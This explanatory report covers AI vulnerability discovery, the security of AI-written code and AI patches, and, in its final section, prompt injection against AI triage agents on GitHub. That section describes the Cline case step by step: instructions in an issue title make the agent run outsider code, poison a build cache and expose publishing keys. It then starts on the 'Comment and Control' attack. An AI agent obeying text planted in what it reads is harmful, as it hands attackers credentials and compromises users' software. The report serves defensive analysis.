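The strongest evidence of a gain comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

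Both results appear in Anthropic's May update, and Anthropic has an interest in making its model look good. Mozilla's comparison also does not separate the effect of a better model from that of any extra search effort. But Mozilla fixed what it found, so its users gained some protection once they updated their browsers. For Cloudflare, the update gives only the number of bugs found.

Both companies control their own code and pay people to repair it, which seems to make a large difference. Business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to these customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

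### Whether outsiders can check the results

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details. He thought there was "something fishy about the data". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but the lack of data makes that claim hard to check too.

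Anthropic's public ledger is a partial answer. For each finding that the company has reported or plans to report, the ledger contains a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but changing them would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes a finding, outsiders can therefore use the hash to confirm that the company has not rewritten it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). However, a matching hash does not prove that the flaw is real, and the ledger had only 7,349 entries in November, about a fifth of the number of candidates.

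Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the ledger independently. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches for the same date. The ledger may lag because Anthropic reveals most details only when the disclosure period ends, but neither company explains the difference.

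Garrity also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The evidence is weak, because attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if the programme had fixed them before attackers learned of them.

His doubts about accuracy are more persuasive. The dashboard lists 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed as real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, and it excludes reports that skipped review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The other nine were still undecided.

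One project cannot represent the 680 that have received reports, and other results are better. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that of 97 findings checked from Anthropic's new scanning service, 85 met the criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. Still, every mistaken or duplicate report takes up the time of someone who could be writing a fix. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of one another.

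### How the backlog grows

Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme reports 400 flaws a week and maintainers fix 100. After eight weeks, maintainers have received 3,200 reports and fixed 800, so 2,400 are still open. Clearing them would take another 24 weeks even if no more reports arrived.

If maintainers work through the reports in order, the wait for a fix soon exceeds the disclosure period. The backlog grows by 300 reports a week, and every 100 reports add a week to the wait. A report that arrives at the end of week four therefore waits 12 weeks, and one that arrives a week later waits 15. From then on, the usual 90 days end before a fix is ready, and the finder must either publish details of an unfixed flaw or keep them private for longer.

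Finding or checking flaws faster makes the backlog larger. With 800 reports and still only 100 fixes a week, 5,600 reports would be open after eight weeks. Doubling the fixes to 200 a week, with the original 400 reports a week, would leave 1,600 open.

Maintainers can reduce the danger without working faster by fixing the most serious flaws first. If only 100 of each week's 400 reports were serious, they could fix all of those and leave 2,400 minor ones unfixed. But they cannot rely on the model's own ratings to identify the serious ones.

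Anthropic's numbers were smaller than those in the example, but the ratio of reported flaws to patches was worse. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws on its dashboard grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. The gap between the two totals roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and includes a suggested patch when it has one. Many Glasswing members also use the model to write patches, though it is uncertain how many of the missing fixes AI can supply.

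Money may also help. The Atlantic Council notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others provided $12.5 million in March to help maintainers sort through the flood of reports and fix the flaws.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects that ask for them. The company said a shortage of people still limited its ability to check findings. Maintainers who sign up get the results sooner but must do more of the checking themselves.

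### Do known but unpatched flaws make software less safe?

When someone finds a flaw, more people learn about it. The details pass from Anthropic to a security firm and then to maintainers, and someone could leak or steal them at any point. If each of the 2,400 open reports in the example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given week, we would expect between two and three leaks that week.

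Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack users who have not updated. A large number of AI-generated vulnerability reports may also delay fixes for flaws found in other ways, including some that attackers already use. Anthropic acknowledges that a period of fast discovery and slow patching "presents new risks".

The main reply is that attackers will soon find the same flaws anyway. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. If so, keeping quiet would only delay the danger, and defenders would lose their chance to act first.

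This is a good argument for fixing flaws early, but a weaker one for finding more flaws than anyone can fix. If a flaw is still unfixed when attackers discover it, finding it early has achieved little and added the risk of a leak. The argument also assumes that defenders will stay ahead of attackers. They may lose the tool, as customers of two later Anthropic models did in June when the US government ordered access suspended.

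### PHP and the rush to patch

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested both sides of this argument. Researchers at Calif, a security start-up, had found them in August with an OpenAI model, under an OpenAI programme separate from Glasswing. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password.

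The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays WIRED's reporting, states that people had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. OpenAI and Wiz, a Google-owned security firm, later found the flaws independently of Calif. This supports the reply that others will soon make the same discoveries.

The researchers were keeping the flaws secret until a patch was ready, but details got out first. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it detected an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the announcement. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. The attacker may have learned of them through a leak, which would support the case against stockpiling findings, or found them independently, which would support the case for looking for flaws.

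PHP's developers released an emergency patch on 21 October. Cloudflare's chief executive said attackers made thousands of attempts across the company's network in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline (The Straits Times, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code*, 2026).

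Many chose to go offline. The UK took down 32 government services, largely as a precaution, and Dutch and Finnish government sites also went offline. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis took down FRED, its widely used economic data service. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, had seen no successful attack by 24 October, so the visible harm at that point came mainly from the shutdowns. Without the shutdowns and the patch, the damage could have been much greater.

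At first, more than a third of PHP websites had no official fix to install because the initial patches covered only PHP 8.2 and newer, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*. Developers began adapting the fix for some older versions the same day, but by one estimate more than 800,000 internet hosts run versions so old that they will never get a patch.

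### Java and the November outages

In November, Calif said it had found another serious flaw, this time in Java, which about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. Cybernews' *Critical Java flaw that AI found in an hour* (2026) reports that the researchers found it with AI in about an hour and built a working attack in two more. Oracle, which sells commercial Java licences, released a patch on 17 November, and the US cyber security agency CISA urged organisations to install it immediately. Two days later, there was still no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, according to Financial Express' *What is Java4Shell, and how can companies protect themselves*.

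The patch arrived during a week of outages at banks, airlines, technology companies and the NSA. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, attributed the bank and NSA outages to a rush of patches for flaws that AI had discovered, but argued that the patches might have prevented something worse. The evidence that the patches caused the outages is reasonably good for the NSA and poor for the banks.

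The NSA officially attributed the failure of its classified network on 17 November to "scheduled routine maintenance" and did not mention any newly found flaw. According to Mint's *NSA outage*, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that the agency had been patching major vulnerabilities discovered in October and that some systems had not restarted as expected. Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*, citing CNN, identifies those vulnerabilities as the PHP flaws. Other officials told reporters that nobody had fully established the cause.

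On the banks, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) mentions only a technical issue at JPMorgan Chase. It also quotes Clayton as saying that many organisations were patching and upgrading at the same time, but that is too general to explain what went wrong at a particular bank. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the outages were unrelated. Two had other explanations. Financial Express' *Oracle Java faces cyber attack risk* reports that Microsoft's outage began when the company redirected user traffic, and that a routing failure grounded flights.

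There is also no good evidence that the Java patch caused any of these outages. JPMorgan's outage came the day before Oracle released the patch. The NSA's came on the day of the release, but Volz and Freedman found no clear connection in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*.

The NSA's experience points to a risk in patching faster. Anthropic recommends that organisations spend less time testing patches before installing them, because attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw. But less testing makes a patch more likely to break something. The NSA could reportedly use other networks for urgent communications while it restored the one that had failed. An organisation with no such backup has to choose between running software with a known flaw and risking an outage from a hastily tested patch.

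## Studies of AI-written code and AI-generated security fixes

When AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, as in Project Glasswing, an obvious remedy is to have AI write the fixes too. These fixes are new code, and AI-written code often has security flaws of its own. An organisation that relies on AI fixes therefore also relies on a way to catch the bad ones, usually tests and a human reviewer. It can easily overlook both when it buys a repair tool.

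### Early experiments with coding assistants

In 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. (Microsoft's Security Copilot, the assistant for analysts, is a different product.) In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, each of which could easily be completed with a well-known security mistake. Copilot produced 1,689 completed programs, which the researchers checked by hand and with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns associated with known flaws. They judged about 40% of the programs to be vulnerable.

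That figure does not apply to ordinary code, because Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose risky situations. It also does not show that Copilot was worse than a programmer, because the study did not have programmers complete the same programs.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting text. Of the participants, 33 could use an assistant built on an OpenAI model and 14 worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into rewording their requests tended to write more secure code.

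The study was small, and both experiments used models that are now several generations old. The false confidence may matter more than the error rate, since people who think their code is secure have little reason to check it.

### Testing function and security together

A program that does nothing will resist every attack, so newer benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) check whether code works as well as whether it is secure. In *DualGauge* (2025), for example, the functional tests compare a program's output with the expected output, while each security test attempts a specific attack and defines a result that the attack must not achieve. Both kinds of test grade the program on what it does, not on how its code looks.

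Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, applied this approach to 150 vulnerabilities from real software. They removed the vulnerable code and asked AI agents to write it again. Each vulnerability was used in three tasks (filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the program), for a total of 450. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security, much as a casual user's might.

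The six agents in the study wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that also passed the security tests for only 16.4% to 25.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, wrote working code for 89.1% of the tasks, but about 72% of that code was vulnerable.

In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a component that imports data from an uploaded archive. Its version passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used a file-reading method that let the contents of the uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program created, which an attacker can exploit to run code. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer version of the same method and passed.

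The agents did best on memory safety tasks, succeeding on 34.3% of them. In these tasks, the code must not read or write beyond the space reserved for it. The checks needed are close to the code being written, and a careful programmer would include them anyway. The agents succeeded on 2.4% of tasks where the program had to refuse to contact addresses chosen by an attacker, and on 0.7% of tasks where it had to withhold sensitive information. These defences depend on policies that were not in the instructions, such as who may see which data.

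Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with four of the agents, adding one sentence to each task to ask for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Works, no reminder | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
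| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder improved results for three of the four and took very little effort. But it barely helped agents withhold information or refuse dangerous addresses, probably because a general request for security does not specify which data is private.

The benchmark has no human comparison group. Wu and colleagues selected 150 cases in which people had written vulnerable code, so a human success rate of zero would only reflect that selection. They also favoured the more difficult vulnerabilities. The best agent's 25.1% therefore does not measure how much ordinary AI-written code is secure, or show whether people would do better if they started the same tasks afresh.

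*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much more favourable result on a different set of tasks. It tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet 5.5 model on 48 tasks, five times each. When instructed to check only that its code worked, the agent produced code that was both functional and secure on a single attempt 86.7% of the time. The newer model may account for some of the difference from Wu and colleagues' results, but the choice of tasks probably accounts for more.

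Trying again did not help much. Six of the 48 tasks had no secure solution in any of the five attempts. When the researchers also asked for security, the share of secure solutions rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share of working ones fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose by barely a percentage point.

### Code in real repositories

Other researchers look for AI-written code in software repositories. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched GitHub for comments crediting one of four AI tools and found 82,413 candidate files, more than 90% of them attributed to ChatGPT. The study ran CodeQL on 7,703 files and found at least one recognised type of weakness in about 12%.

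This rate is far below the failure rates in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but the two measure different things. Many ordinary files do nothing that affects security. CodeQL looks for known patterns, so it can miss a program that works as written but reveals data it should keep private, and it can also raise false alarms.

The 12% has no human baseline either. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that studies of this kind do not compare each AI-written file with a human version that does the same job. These studies also depend on people labelling their code as AI-written. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) instead looked for traces that AI tools leave in a project's change records, and found AI-written changes from 29 tools in 6,699 established projects. Neither method can find AI code that left no trace.

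Studies that compare AI-written and human-written code disagree about how large the difference in security is. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by human developers and three AI models. It classified the security flaws using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI-generated code.

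Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found that human and AI code in real projects differed little on most measures. Security results varied by programming language. They collected 19,816 files whose comments credited an AI tool, then worked out which functions or files each comment referred to. In checks, this step was correct for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

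The human code used for comparison came from the same project as the AI code and predated the first known use of AI there. It was in the same language and of similar length where possible. This controls for differences between projects, although the human code does not necessarily do the same job as the AI code.

Mao and colleagues think the small differences suggest that developers use AI carefully in real work. If so, the result applies to AI code that a person has chosen, edited and reviewed, and one could not expect the same from a project that removed those people. Developers who openly credit an AI tool may also be more careful than those who do not.

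Some evidence on bugs in general favours AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a survey of 180 million repositories, found that developers undid changes by Claude Code 32% less often than human changes. Changes by each of the three agents it examined also came just before a bug fix to the same file less often than chance would predict. However, developers only undo or fix problems they notice, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years because the program appears to work.

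### How a patch can stop the exploit and leave the flaw

An automated repair system usually begins by building an exploit, such as a specially made file, that triggers the flaw. It then finds the responsible code, writes a patch and checks the patch by running the exploit again and running the project's own tests.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) points out that many patching systems validate a patch with the same evidence they used to design it. If that evidence is a single exploit, a patch that blocks only that exploit will pass.

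People make the same mistake. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder, but an attacker could name a file inside the archive so that the library wrote it somewhere else. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that the file's full path began with the path of the chosen folder. This stopped the reported attack, but an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. For example, if the chosen folder was called "target", a path into "target_EVIL" passed the check.

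The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later by adding the separator that marks the end of a folder's name. Rerunning the original exploit would not have revealed the gap.

A patch can also block legitimate uses of the software. One that refused to unpack any archive would stop every attack of this kind but make the library useless. The project's tests should catch such an obvious failure, but they may miss a smaller one, such as a patch that rejects a rare but valid file type.

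If a patch prevents the program from building, the exploit cannot run, and a system that doesn't check for this might record the patch as a successful repair. P2Patch, a system by Iranmanesh and colleagues, treats such a result as inconclusive. It also stops the agent that writes the patch from changing or deleting the exploits used to test it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and commercial repair tools

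In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA had planted 70 flaws in the code. It reported that the systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of those.

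The average cost per task was about $152, which is cheap for professional security work. This average includes money spent on tasks the systems failed, so it is not the cost of a correct patch. It presumably excludes the cost of developing the systems and the time maintainers need to review the results.

The totals also combine the work of all seven teams, so an organisation that bought one of these systems should expect it to find fewer flaws. A patch counted as a success if it passed the competition's checks. Passing is strong evidence that the patch worked, but it does not rule out a gap like the one in plexus-utils.

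Two large AI companies announced similar tools soon afterwards. Google introduced CodeMender in October 2025 and said it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the previous six months. CodeMender checks its patches with program analysis and tests, and a separate AI model looks for unintended changes. At launch, Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

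CodeMender can also rewrite code to remove a whole class of flaws. In the image library libwebp, it added annotations that make the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, insert memory checks. Such a change can protect against flaws nobody has found yet, so it depends less on a particular exploit.

OpenAI announced Aardvark the same month. It analyzes a project to identify what needs protection, monitors changes to the code, and tries to exploit suspected flaws in an isolated environment. It then attaches a suggested patch for a person to review. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of known and planted flaws in a set of test repositories, but this figure does not measure how often the patches are correct. In March 2026, OpenAI released a successor called Codex Security.

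Google's count of 72 has a similar limitation. It shows that CodeMender can produce useful fixes, but without knowing how many patches Google's reviewers rejected, we cannot work out how reliable it would be for a customer with no such reviewers.

### Rechecking patches with stronger tests

Suppose an AI system writes 100 patches, of which 90 pass the tests but only 70 are correct. If every correct patch passes, 20 of the 90 accepted patches are wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% pass rate even though about 22% of the patches its customers install are wrong.

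Stronger tests can reduce this share. If a second set of tests catches half of the wrong patches and rejects none of the right ones, 80 patches remain, of which 10 (12.5%) are wrong. But nobody knows in advance which tests are missing.

P2Patch tries to find them by attacking its own patches. One agent builds an exploit, and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. If it succeeds, the new exploit becomes another test that the patch must pass, and the process repeats for up to four rounds.

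Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In 41% of the runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had blocked the original exploit. With three other models, the figure ranged from 31% to 47%. Some of the new exploits may have been minor variations on earlier ones, because the system did not automatically check how different they were. But each one worked, and a system that stopped testing once a patch blocked the original exploit would have missed them all.

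The researchers tested the final patches against separate exploits that they wrote and the agents never saw. One group contained 324 exploits that the project's official fix blocked. The other contained 66 that still worked after the official fix, found for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. The table gives the average share of exploits blocked per vulnerability, counting a failure to produce an acceptable patch as zero.

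| Repair method | Attacks the official fix blocks | Attacks the official fix misses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no exploit to test against | 78.1% | 42.1% | $0.45 |
| P2Patch | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |

The extra $1.64 seems worth spending on most security flaws. Most of the measurable gain came from the repeated attacks. Giving the repair agent a single working exploit made too little difference to distinguish from chance.

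These scores cannot directly show whether AI or human patches are better, because the official fixes score 100% in the first column and zero in the second by definition. Across all 390 attacks, the official fixes blocked 324 (83%), P2Patch about 300 (77%) and the single attempt about 257 (66%). The human fixes are ahead on this count, but a different mix of attacks could easily change the order. GLM 5.2, a stronger model, did better than Haiku, averaging 92.1% in the first column and 79.5% in the second.

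Even after the extra rounds, P2Patch with Haiku produced 98 acceptable patches, of which only 76 blocked every attack in the first group. The other 22, or about 22%, left a known gap that the official fix had closed. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, but it suggests that the example is not too pessimistic.

Older methods did worse in the same tests. LoopRepair, another research system, accepts a patch if it stops one input that crashes the program. The researchers ran it on 40 vulnerabilities, and it reported patches for 30. Of the 39 cases they could measure, only 10 had a patch that blocked every attack in the first group.

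The researchers designed both P2Patch and the tests, so an independent replication would be useful. They acknowledge that the models' training data may have included some of these public vulnerabilities and their fixes. That could make all the scores too high, but it is less likely to explain the difference between two methods that use the same model.

### Fixes that introduce new flaws

A patch can also leave the original flaw in place and add a new one. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) looks for new flaws in patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Most of these tasks are unrelated to security, but the projects' developers had already solved them, and their solutions provide a useful human baseline.

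The researchers ran three tools that scan code for flaws and kept only the findings that at least two tools agreed on. In the current version of the paper, they then inspected each one by hand.

| Who wrote the patches | Tasks | Confirmed new flaws | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
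| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands agent | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover agent | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb agent | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

In one case, the task was to strengthen a project's protection for stored passwords. Instead of using the good method already in the project, Llama 3.3 wrote a weaker one that included a check using MD5, an outdated algorithm that makes stolen passwords much easier to guess. In another case, OpenHands solved a database problem in the web framework Django by bypassing its normal protections, which could let an attacker insert database commands.

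An earlier version of the paper claimed that Llama 3.3 introduced "nearly 9x" as many new vulnerabilities as developers did, 185 compared with 20. Those counts relied on agreement between tools, without manual inspection. In the current version, manual inspection confirmed 135 of Llama's 185 findings and 12 of the developers' 17. The paper does not explain why the developers' count before inspection fell from 20 to 17. Llama's confirmed total is about 11 times the developers', which is slightly worse for the AI than the earlier ratio.

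A much smaller comparison in the same paper seems to point the other way. Sajadi and colleagues checked 60 warnings that they had discarded because only one tool raised them, and found that six identified newly added insecure code, four in developers' patches and two in AI patches. They did this to see what the two-tool rule misses, and they warn against using the results to estimate error rates. The results do not mean that developers introduced twice as many flaws as AI.

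However, the check casts some doubt on the 11-fold difference. The tools raised about 1,400 warnings in each group over the full set of tasks, and the two-tool rule discarded most of them. If one in ten of the discarded warnings in each group were real, the totals would be about 260 for Llama and 150 for developers, a less than twofold difference. The ratio is therefore very sensitive to any flaws the method missed. These totals are only a rough illustration, because the sample was tiny and the paper's counts for the individual tools do not match its totals.

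The earlier version linked the flaws to greater autonomy, because OpenHands had the most freedom to run commands and edit files. In the current version, Sajadi and colleagues write that their results do not establish autonomy as the cause. Three tasks account for 35 of OpenHands' 44 flaws, and the agent's change for one of them was more than 500,000 lines long.

The paper's account of patch size has also changed. The earlier version associated flaws with more files and more lines of generated code. In the current results, flawed Llama patches still changed more files on average but contained fewer lines.

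Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. The newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three flaws and developers introduced two, but these counts are too small to tell which is safer. Every system had confirmed flaws in well under 1% of tasks, though the true rates are probably higher because the researchers filtered their findings strictly. OpenHands, AutoCodeRover and HoneyComb each solved fewer than a third of the tasks, so developers might never have accepted many of the flawed patches.

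### What human review adds and costs

Human reviewers can notice problems that no exploit will reveal. In the P2Patch experiments, two people independently examined every patch that passed the automated checks, without knowing which model wrote it. They looked for unintended changes to the program, weakened security checks, new risks and interference with the tests.

They rejected one of 99 patches from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 of 92 (about 28%) from GPT-5.6-luna. An organisation that trusted the automated checks would have accepted all 27. Because the rejection rate differs between models, a buyer cannot assume that a low rate will continue after a vendor changes the model behind a product.

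But some patches that passed review were still incomplete. The 22 accepted Haiku patches with known gaps had passed the same two reviewers, who had not seen the researchers' separate exploits. Reviewers seem to be better at spotting an unwanted change than at imagining an attack the patch fails to stop, so their time may be best spent writing new tests as well as reading the patch.

Review is also expensive compared with generating a patch. In the earlier example, suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each of the 90 patches that passed, catches 15 of the 20 wrong ones and rejects none of the right ones. About 7% of the remaining 75 patches would still be wrong. At an assumed $100 an hour, review would cost $9,000, or $600 for each wrong patch caught. At P2Patch's average cost, running it on 100 vulnerabilities would cost $209. Reviewing every patch also leaves known flaws open for longer.

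An organisation under pressure to save time may cut review first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code contributions per quarter in open-source AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of contributions showed traces of AI use. Human review generally declined as signs of automation increased, and contributions from people who submitted hundreds per quarter received far fewer comments.

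The difference in review between AI and other contributions disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. A few very prolific contributors therefore probably account for much of the gap, and AI code itself may not be the reason for it. This is still a concern for automated repair, because a tool that produces hundreds of patches is also a very prolific contributor.

Another AI model could do some of the reviewing. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent wrote working, secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six agents did so for 198. A different model might therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, whereas a model that checks its own work may miss an error for the same reason it made it. No agent succeeded on the other 252 tasks, so even a varied group of AI reviewers could miss many mistakes.

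Organisations could also reserve human review for the riskiest patches. Sajadi and colleagues suggest having a person review unusually large changes and limiting how many files an agent may edit at once. These measures would have stopped the 500,000-line change, but they have not tested how many flaws the measures would prevent. The measures would not catch a small patch with a subtle gap, such as the one in plexus-utils, where the maintainers had left out a single separator.

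## AI review and triage agents taken over through the text they read

A project that receives more bug reports and patches than its maintainers can handle may let an AI agent read them first. Strangers write much of that text, so they can try to give the agent instructions. Such an attack could only make the log assistants described earlier give bad advice, but many review and triage agents can run commands and access credentials.

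The main cases took place on GitHub, a website where developers store and work on code. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public project. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, can start a job when either happens. The job may use secrets, such as the keys that let a program change code or publish software.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) found about 30,300 public job files that referred to Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions in September 2026, compared with about 2,200 for OpenAI's agent and 1,600 for Google's.

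### How an issue title could expose Cline's publishing keys

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to triage new issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run any command on the machine hosting the job.

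The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and reply to issues but not change the code, and its job held no publishing keys. Someone who checked only that job might have considered it safe.

The danger came from the build cache, where automated jobs save files so that later jobs need not download them again. Jobs on a project's main branch share a cache on GitHub, even if they have no reason to use it. Cline's nightly release job loaded files from the same cache and did hold publishing keys. An attack could therefore proceed in three steps:

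1. An outsider opens an issue with instructions in its title, and the agent follows them and runs the outsider's code.
2. That code replaces files in the cache with altered versions.
3. The nightly release job loads the altered files, which can then steal the publishing keys.

Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the problem and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). When he tested the first step on a copy of Cline's project, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, followed his instructions every time. A month before Cline added the agent, GitHub had changed how it clears full caches, which made the second step much faster.

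Separate keys for nightly test versions would not have helped. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tied keys to the publisher, so a key for the nightly version could also publish the main one. The same was true on npm, a registry of JavaScript software, because both versions of Cline's command-line tool belonged to the same package.

### The unauthorised release of 17 February

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key. The npm page that Cline used to check its work showed no active keys, although the exposed one still worked.

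The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously and claimed to have working keys for Cline. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every key.

On 17 February, someone used the remaining npm key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The unauthorised release did not affect Cline's code editor extensions, and Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data.

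The figure of about 4,000 downloads is plausible but poorly sourced. Intelligibberish's *Clinejection* (2026), a separate article with the same name, reports 4,000 compromised developer machines, while Cline's post-mortem gives no count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report that the package had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Some of those downloads probably came from automated systems, so the number of affected developers may be lower.

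The post-mortem confirms that the triage agent created a path to the publishing keys and that the intruder used one of those keys, but it does not explain how the intruder got it. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, with traces matching a cache-attack tool he had published. He considered the triage agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it.

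SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* agrees that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found. This is likely, given the traces and the anonymous email. If the intruder stole the key some other way, the release would not be an example of a real attack through a triage agent, though the agent still left Cline exposed for 50 days.

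Ordinary mistakes also contributed. Cline left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days, and the February release would have failed if Cline had deleted the right key.

### Three vendors' agents in April 2026

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he called "Comment and Control", which worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the research. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and on Guan's account, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

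| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checks pull requests for security flaws | Handles issues and routine coding tasks | Writes code to resolve issues |
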